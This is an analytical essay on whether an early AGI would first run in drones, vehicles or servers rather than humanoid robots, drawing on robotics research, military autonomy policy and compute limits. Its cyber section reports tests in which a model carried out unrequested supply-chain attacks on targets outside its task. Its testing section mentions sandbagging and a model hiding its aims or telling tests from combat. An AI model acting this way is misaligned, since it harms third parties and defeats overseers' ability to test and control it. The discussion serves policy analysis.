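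The case for humanoids as all-purpose workers depends on their hands, and Brooks challenges it on this point in a 2025 essay. Training on huge amounts of data has worked for recognising speech, labelling images and producing language, but in each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that kept the information people need. Speech programs, for example, usually cut a recording into slices of about 25 milliseconds and measure the strength of different pitches in each, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Nobody has developed comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch.

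Brooks then argues that touch is essential to human dexterity. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment from the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman picked up and lit a match in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A video of skilled hands shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or when the match began to slip. He concludes that companies training robots on video alone are collecting the wrong data, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

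Brooks has a commercial interest here, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids. So do companies that expect faster progress. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips for robots, said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved, according to Scientific American.

Several readers challenged Brooks in comments under his essay. One mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. A robotics researcher drew the opposite lesson from the match experiment. The woman in that experiment had relied on her fingertips all her life, yet she found another method within about 20 seconds, and with practice she might have become nearly as quick as before. He added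 that his laboratory's soft robot hands can handle objects without any sensors, because the material adapts to the object's shape. He still agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion.

The most serious challenge to Brooks's argument came from a reader who compared touch with language. Language models became proficient from text alone, despite the old objection about grounding, so perhaps enough video could make up for missing touch. The reader acknowledged that the internet supplied a vast amount of text but has no similar store of data on dexterity. Other sensors might fill part of the gap, and Brooks said he had no objection to them. His argument is therefore convincing against training on ordinary video alone, but weaker as a forecast for the whole field, since developers can add touch sensors if video proves insufficient.

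Brooks's ten-year forecast is weaker still when applied to AGI, because it assumes that people do the research. An AGI might design better hands and touch sensors much faster, although someone would still have to manufacture and test them. In its first months, an AGI would have to use machines that already existed.

### Does one robot brain fit many bodies?

A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on images, language and robot movements and then adapt to particular robots. At each step, the model receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and the current positions of the robot's joints, and produces the next short movement. Developers often start from a model that already understands pictures and text, so it mainly has to learn how to move from the robot data.

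Robots have different numbers of joints, so a model that controls many kinds of robot needs a way to express movement that suits them all. Developers can have the model output only where the gripper should go and whether it should close, and let each robot's software work out the joint angles. They can also share most of the network across robots and give each type of body its own final layer, which turns the shared network's output into commands for that body's motors.

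In 2023 Google DeepMind and a group of academic laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, mostly arms, in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. A model trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods on robots that had little data. In 2024 researchers trained a single model called CrossFormer on recordings from 20 kinds of robot, including arms, wheeled robots and four-legged ones, and found that it could also steer a small drone. It performed about as well as models trained for one type of body, but not clearly better, so there was little sign that training on one shape improved performance on another. In September 2025 DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could transfer some skills from a pair of table-mounted arms to a humanoid.

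A robot's shape matters less than it used to for recognising objects and planning a task, but it still matters a great deal for balance and contact with the ground. Ning and colleagues trained separate controllers for rolling, walking and skating on a single robot, and more for switching between modes. Zhao and colleagues had to train a controller specifically for casters. In Calvert's system, an operator instead builds each behaviour from ready-made steps. His team has used it on at least five humanoids, and he says the results are competitive with those of the latest learned systems. Foundation models have therefore not yet replaced engineering for a particular body.

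This reduces the humanoid's advantage in training data. If a model can learn what a cup is from human video and how to grip from thousands of hours of data from ordinary robot arms, a wheeled machine with a simple gripper can benefit from both. Putting an AGI into an existing drone or vehicle also becomes easier, because engineers could keep the machine's own control software and let the AGI choose where it goes.

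### Would a specialised body be safer?

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue for specialised robots on security grounds. They worry that an enemy could take control of millions of robots in homes, streets and factories through a single software update. A hacked humanoid could do far more harm than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner because its body lets it open doors, use tools and attack people.

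One proposal applies a rule from computer security, that a system should have only the functions it needs. Under this rule, a robot that never has to pick anything up shouldn't have hands, and one with a simple job shouldn't carry a computer powerful enough to run an AGI. The proposal also calls for limits on speed and grip strength, and for software updates only through a cable at an approved charging station. Its main concern is a highly mobile robot with skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI.

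Their argument only partly supports the forecast that the first AGI will go into non-humanoid machines. They favour specialised shapes, but one of their example policies would ban AGI from robot controllers and use narrow AI instead. They also recognise that a specialised machine can be very dangerous. In their example of an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which requires no humanoids, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks while other vehicles block the roads.

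Vermeer and colleagues focus mainly on civilian robots and leave aside those a country builds for its own wars. They would ban armed, generally capable robots with AGI from all civilian uses, even if armed forces were allowed to use them. A military owner might accept more risk in exchange for a more useful machine. But an enemy could hack or capture the robot, so the case for leaving out unnecessary abilities applies to armies too.

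### What do people buy, and what do armies test?

Humanoids are still a very small part of the robot market. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most of these were arms fixed in place. Ukraine alone planned to buy about 4.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2025, more than 300 times Omdia's figure for humanoids. These drones may last only one flight, so the number in service at once is much smaller. Even so, armed forces have far more experience buying, maintaining and replacing drones than humanoids.

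Humanoid sales are growing fast from this small base. Buyers are choosing robots to suit today's AI, and a much more capable AI could make a general-purpose body more valuable. Vermeer and colleagues note that many of the leading humanoid makers are Chinese and that China's government supports the industry, so the Chinese army could probably obtain large numbers of humanoids.

Armed forces are interested in humanoids, but the documented work is mostly research, whereas drones are already in routine use. The US Office of Naval Research helped to pay for Calvert's project through grants with names such as "SquadBot". In a demonstration for that office in July 2024, Nadia entered a mock building, searched several rooms, cleared a blocked doorway and moved furniture to reach a hidden object, all in 7 minutes and 45 seconds. Researchers have also tested the humanoid Valkyrie for bomb disposal,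 where a robot might have to work in a building designed for people. Foundation, an American start-up, is openly developing its Phantom humanoid for both military and industrial use.

If a military AGI got a body soon after its creation, there is perhaps a 90% chance that its first regular work would be in a drone, vehicle or vessel. Armies already own these machines in large numbers, and a humanoid would have to be available and better at the particular job to be chosen instead. The estimate would fall if the AGI stayed on servers for several years while humanoids became cheap and reliable.

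The meaning of the word "humanoid" could also change in that time. Brooks expects makers to replace robots' legs with wheels and give some robots one arm or three, but still call them humanoids. Under a definition based on overall shape, some of those machines would count as non-humanoid.

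## Do weapons and military vehicles need general intelligence?

Armed forces already own machines that an AGI could control, but they would need a reason to prefer it to narrow AI. Electronic jamming could provide one. The argument has five steps:

1. An enemy jams the radio link between a machine and its operator.
2. The machine then has to decide for itself what to do.
3. The enemy keeps changing tactics, so the machine meets situations that no programmer foresaw, and fixed rules fail.
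4. A machine with broad competence copes with these situations better than one with a single skill.
5. Armies therefore have a stronger reason than companies to put general intelligence into machines.

If this is right, an army would have a reason both to develop AGI and to install it in a drone, so the two halves of the forecast support each other. The steps in this argument come from separate debates about military autonomy, and many people who accept the first two aren't thinking about AGI.

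### What happens when the link breaks?

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can't pick out its operator's commands. Both armies in Ukraine have good reason to jam drones. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, and operators can strike from a distance.

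Some drones can now finish an attack alone. In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but a drone that then lost its signal could correct its course, pick out targets with its onboard vision software and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, first used in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. That description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which had to infer its abilities from the outside.

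These drones support the first two steps, but they don't show that a machine needs general intelligence to act alone. Autonomy is how much a machine does without a person, which is separate from generality, the range of tasks it can do. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself. It was arguably a fully autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though that was the only task it could do.

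Armies can also resist jamming in ways that need no extra intelligence. An operator can choose the target while the link still works and leave only the final dive to the machine, as with early versions of the American Switchblade 600. Operators can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it and is immune to radio jamming. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay on AGI and international security, includes a photograph of a Ukrainian field covered in these cables.

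### How narrow are today's machines?

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 examples of military systems that use AI, drawn from public information for 2019 to 2024. The examples were chosen to show variety, so the counts below don't measure how common each kind is.

| Where it works | Systems listed | Deployed | Typical jobs |
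|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and networks | 7 | 4 | Summarising reports, suggesting targets, coordinating drones |
| Air | 9 | 6 | Scouting, or circling until a target appears and then crashing into it |
| Land | 6 | 3 | Carrying weapons, countering drones, guarding a border |
| Sea | 4 | 1 | Patrolling, scouting, hunting submarines |

Each machine has only a few jobs. The software that flies the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its targets, would be useless for driving Estonia's THeMIS ground vehicle.

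In Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030*, Joshua Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says air is the easiest setting for autonomous machines and sea is a little harder, while ground "has been very difficult" because it is cluttered and changes quickly. The Army's driverless vehicles ran into the same trouble in the 1980s. This complicates the argument from jamming, because armies have had the most success with autonomous machines in the air, where the machines need the least understanding of their surroundings, and have made slower progress on the ground, where broad competence would help most.

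Uncrewed "wingmen" that fly with piloted aircraft are a more demanding case. They have to keep their place in a formation, follow a pilot's instructions and react to enemy aircraft. These skills all belong to air combat, and the pilot nearby can supply the wider judgement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list one wingman, the American XQ-58A Valkyrie, as still in development. The US Air Force flew two newer designs, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, for the first time in 2025.

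The US Army's plans also divide autonomy into separate jobs. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists what the Army wants to field by fiscal 2028: autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles, resupply boats, machines that breach obstacles, systems that scout for targets, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army can buy and test a resupply boat without waiting for a general machine that could, in principle, do all of these jobs.

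Armies often give their machines less freedom than the technology allows. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets and coordinate with each other, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that none of its AI selected or struck targets autonomously. That statement is hard to reconcile with older defensive weapons that fire automatically at incoming missiles, but it indicates how the Pentagon wants people to see its newer systems.

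The same news report describes a revised US targeting manual, which commanders approved in April 2026. It warns that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is good evidence that the US military expects more autonomy, but a very fast narrow system could meet the same need, so it is only weak evidence that the military expects to need AGI in its weapons.

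### Do surprises call for general intelligence?

The argument's third step has solid support. AI often performs much worse outside the conditions in which developers trained and tested it, a weakness that engineers call brittleness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Even a system trained on many landscapes may do badly in the tropics if developers tune and test it only in temperate Europe. An enemy also has good reason to look for such weaknesses and to create unfamiliar conditions on purpose, with decoys or unusual camouflage.

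General intelligence would help here, because a person who had seen tanks only in forests would still recognise one in a desert. But armies can also deal with surprises by having the machine do less. It can abandon the attack, fly home or wait for the link to return. People can then study what went wrong and change the software before the next flight. The Pentagon's rules require tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomous functions with new data. This is practical for a drone that flies for half an hour, since people can supply the general intelligence between flights.

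Greater intelligence also can't extend a weapon's permission to attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. A more intelligent swarm might work out where the tanks had gone, but it would still be unclear whether the drones had permission to hunt them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on a formation.

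The case for broad competence is stronger when a mission is long and nobody can step in. Boeing's Orca, a long-range submarine drone, is out of contact for much of its voyage even if nobody jams it, because seawater blocks most radio signals. During several weeks at sea it might snag a fishing net, lose a pump and meet a vessel missing from its database. Giving up might mean losing an expensive boat, whereas a driverless car can usually pull over and call for help. Militaries therefore probably have a somewhat stronger need than companies for machines that can cope alone.

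Even so, the submarine needs to be good at seamanship, repairs and recognising ships, but not at contract law or organic chemistry, which full AGI would include. Developers might have to build a general mind first to get a reliable submarine pilot, but present systems show no sign of this. The argument is therefore a reason for militaries to want broader AI, but it doesn't show that they need full AGI on board.

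### Would an AGI fit on board?

Jamming matters only if the machine can do its own computing, and frontier models need a lot of memory. Nobody knows how large an AGI would be, but a large model of 2026 gives a starting point. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. Engineers can shrink each parameter to half a byte with some loss of precision, so the model needs:

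1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 525 gigabytes (GB)

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a small computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, has 128 GB of memory and draws up to 130 watts. Four of them have 512 GB, slightly too little for the model, so running it would take five. Together they would draw up to 650 watts.

Suppose a small drone has a 200 watt-hour battery and uses 500 watts to fly, so it can stay up for 24 minutes. Running the five computers at full power would raise its power use to 1,150 watts and cut its flight time to about 10 minutes, even if the computers weighed nothing.

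Speed is also a problem. Language models produce text in pieces about as long as a short word, and a model that uses all its parameters has to read all 525 GB from memory for each piece. A Jetson Thor reads about 273 GB a second. Five of them together would need roughly 0.4 seconds per piece, or 38 seconds for a plan of 100 pieces. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover about 770 metres in that time. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each piece. If this one used a tenth of them, the plan would take about four seconds, which is fast enough to choose a route but too slow to dodge a net.

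Cost may matter even more. Each computer cost about $3,000 in large orders at launch, so five would add $15,000 to a drone that might otherwise cost $1,000. Suppose the simple drone hits its target 30% of the time and the intelligent one 90%. An army could spend $16,000 on one intelligent drone and expect 0.9 hits, or on 16 simple ones and expect 4.8. The simple drones would miss more often, which might be unacceptable near civilians. But the Pentagon's latest plans favour cheap machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robots should begin work by October 2027. Its mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying equipment worth more than the drones it loses.

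Defenders of onboard AGI have three replies.

Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a method called distillation. At half a byte each, 128 GB could hold up to 256 billion parameters, though the model also needs some of that memory to run. A small model can often match a large one on chosen tasks, but it has less room for rarely used knowledge, which helps in unexpected situations. If developers kept only the skills needed for flying, the result would be narrow AI. However, the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics doesn't rule out general intelligence in a small drone.

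**Better chips.** Nvidia's previous generation, from 2022, had up to 64 GB of memory, so the maximum doubled in about three years. At the same pace, it would reach 525 GB around 2031, after slightly more than two more doublings. That is a little after Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system. An AGI might also be much larger than Mistral's model.

**Larger machines.** A standard data-centre server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory and draws about 10 kilowatts. A heavy truck could carry one with a generator, and a warship, which produces several megawatts, could carry dozens. This is the most convincing reply because it needs no new technology, but it supports putting an AGI only in ships, submarines and large vehicles, not in the small drones used in large numbers in Ukraine.

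A truck or ship could also direct nearby drones over short radio links or cables. The AGI would then be housed in non-humanoid machines in the looser sense, which doesn't require onboard computing.

### Would commanders trust it?

An officer who deploys a weapon needs to know what it will do. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but he told a conference that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

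The Department of Defense's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank.

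Contrary to a common belief, the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the original version of 2012. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before full development begins, and again before troops receive them. The officials check, among other things, that:

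- the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions
- developers have tested it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts
- operators can understand it and switch it off
- lawyers have reviewed it

If developers later substantially change a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, it may need a new review. This would be a serious obstacle for an AGI, whose main attraction is that it can take on new missions in new surroundings. The directive also incorporates a principle that military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them, but full AGI is not limited to a defined set of uses.

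To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If a narrow weapon has to work in five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, reaching that confidence for each of the 20 combinations takes about 60,000 attempts, most of them probably in simulation. If the weapon can also carry out 50 kinds of mission, the number rises to 3 million. Dumbacher adds that testers of advanced models have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and scheming, in which it hides what it is trying to do. If an AGI could tell a test from a battle, even 3 million successes might reveal little about how it would behave in combat.

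The rules don't cover unarmed machines, so an AGI could drive a supply truck without the senior review. Weapons that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision can also skip it, and the deputy secretary can waive it for any weapon when there is an urgent military need. The directive binds only the United States, so a Russian or Chinese AGI would face different rules.

American rules may loosen too. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so an AGI would face a later version than the 2023 one. A September memo on weapons that shoot down drones is another sign of impatience. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and asks lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's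 Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

But the White House memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A general system might do this better than a narrow one, for example by noticing that a vehicle shaped like a tank was a film prop surrounded by civilians. It is harder to show that a general system is controllable, because a system that can reason about its orders can also find unexpected ways to carry them out. Until testers can rule that out, many commanders will probably prefer weapons that fail in ways they already know.

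### What can an AGI do for an army without a body?

An army can get military value from AI without putting it into a machine, as cyberattacks with commercial models already show. *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Under the 2025 version of the company's safety framework, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The rating is OpenAI's own, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested the model.

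The institute gave an early version of Astra a cyber task in a simulated network, with OpenAI's safeguards against misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people then install). Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A simulation is easier than a real, defended network, so these figures don't predict success in war. But the tests show that a commercial model has abilities an army would want, and that it sometimes acts without being asked, which would worry a commander.

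An AGI used for cyber operations would run in a data centre and reach its targets through networks, so it wouldn't be limited by battery life or onboard memory. Directive 3000.09 wouldn't apply either, because it excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". An army with a new AGI could therefore use it for cyber operations sooner than in an armed drone. NDTV reports that the Pentagon is also connecting AI agents to help commanders choose targets and manage battles, which doesn't require the agents to have bodies.

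Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects AGI to be a "non-kinetic" technology, one that changes how information flows but does no physical damage by itself. Like electricity or the first digital computers, it would have military effects only once people integrated it with hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a pipeline. She cites Stuxnet, malicious software that disrupted Iranian centrifuges, as an example of code with physical consequences. She also thinks AGI's most acute effects on security would come through information, for instance if deepfakes misled a president's advisers.

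Dumbacher's classification is persuasive that AGI would come first in software and later in weapons, but it is less helpful for estimating how long the gap would last. She lists autonomous weapons as kinetic technologies, so an AGI that controlled a drone would belong partly to both of her groups. An army that had prepared its drones in advance might connect them to an AGI within weeks.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) also expects most AI systems with traits such as stable goals and general intelligence to run on servers, with robots making up only a small share. His forecast of their numbers mainly covers civilian demand, so it is only a weak guide to what an army would do.

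### Why build the machines before AGI arrives?

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that armed forces should prepare for AGI by building what it will lack. He expects AGI to make intelligence abundant, leaving factories, laboratories, test ranges and battlefield data scarce. The country with the most of these would gain the most from AGI. An AGI could design a missile in hours, but people would still have to find the materials, set up an assembly line and test the missile.

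He recommends large, steady orders for cheap weapons that don't last long, so that factories stay busy and can switch quickly to new designs. He also wants the US military to build drones, ground vehicles and uncrewed vessels now, so that the hardware is ready as soon as their software improves. His advice is the best support in the military literature for expecting an AGI to get a non-humanoid body soon after its creation, because an army that followed it would already have thousands of suitable machines.

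Yet Lavelle leaves building AGI to companies and the White House, and pictures it as "a nation of geniuses in a data center", a phrase he borrows from the AI industry. He wants every aircraft, patrol and submarine to send its data home through satellites within seconds, whereas the argument from jamming assumes that these connections will fail. Both views could be partly right, since a submarine could upload its records when it surfaced, and the AGI in the data center could learn from them.

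An AGI in a data centre could also write better narrow software for each machine, which would give an army much of the benefit of general intelligence on the battlefield without an AGI on board. For example, after a day's fighting the AGI could study the recordings, find out why drones had mistaken tractors for tanks, and send a corrected program before morning. The drones would need no more memory than they have now, and testers could check each program against a short list of tasks.
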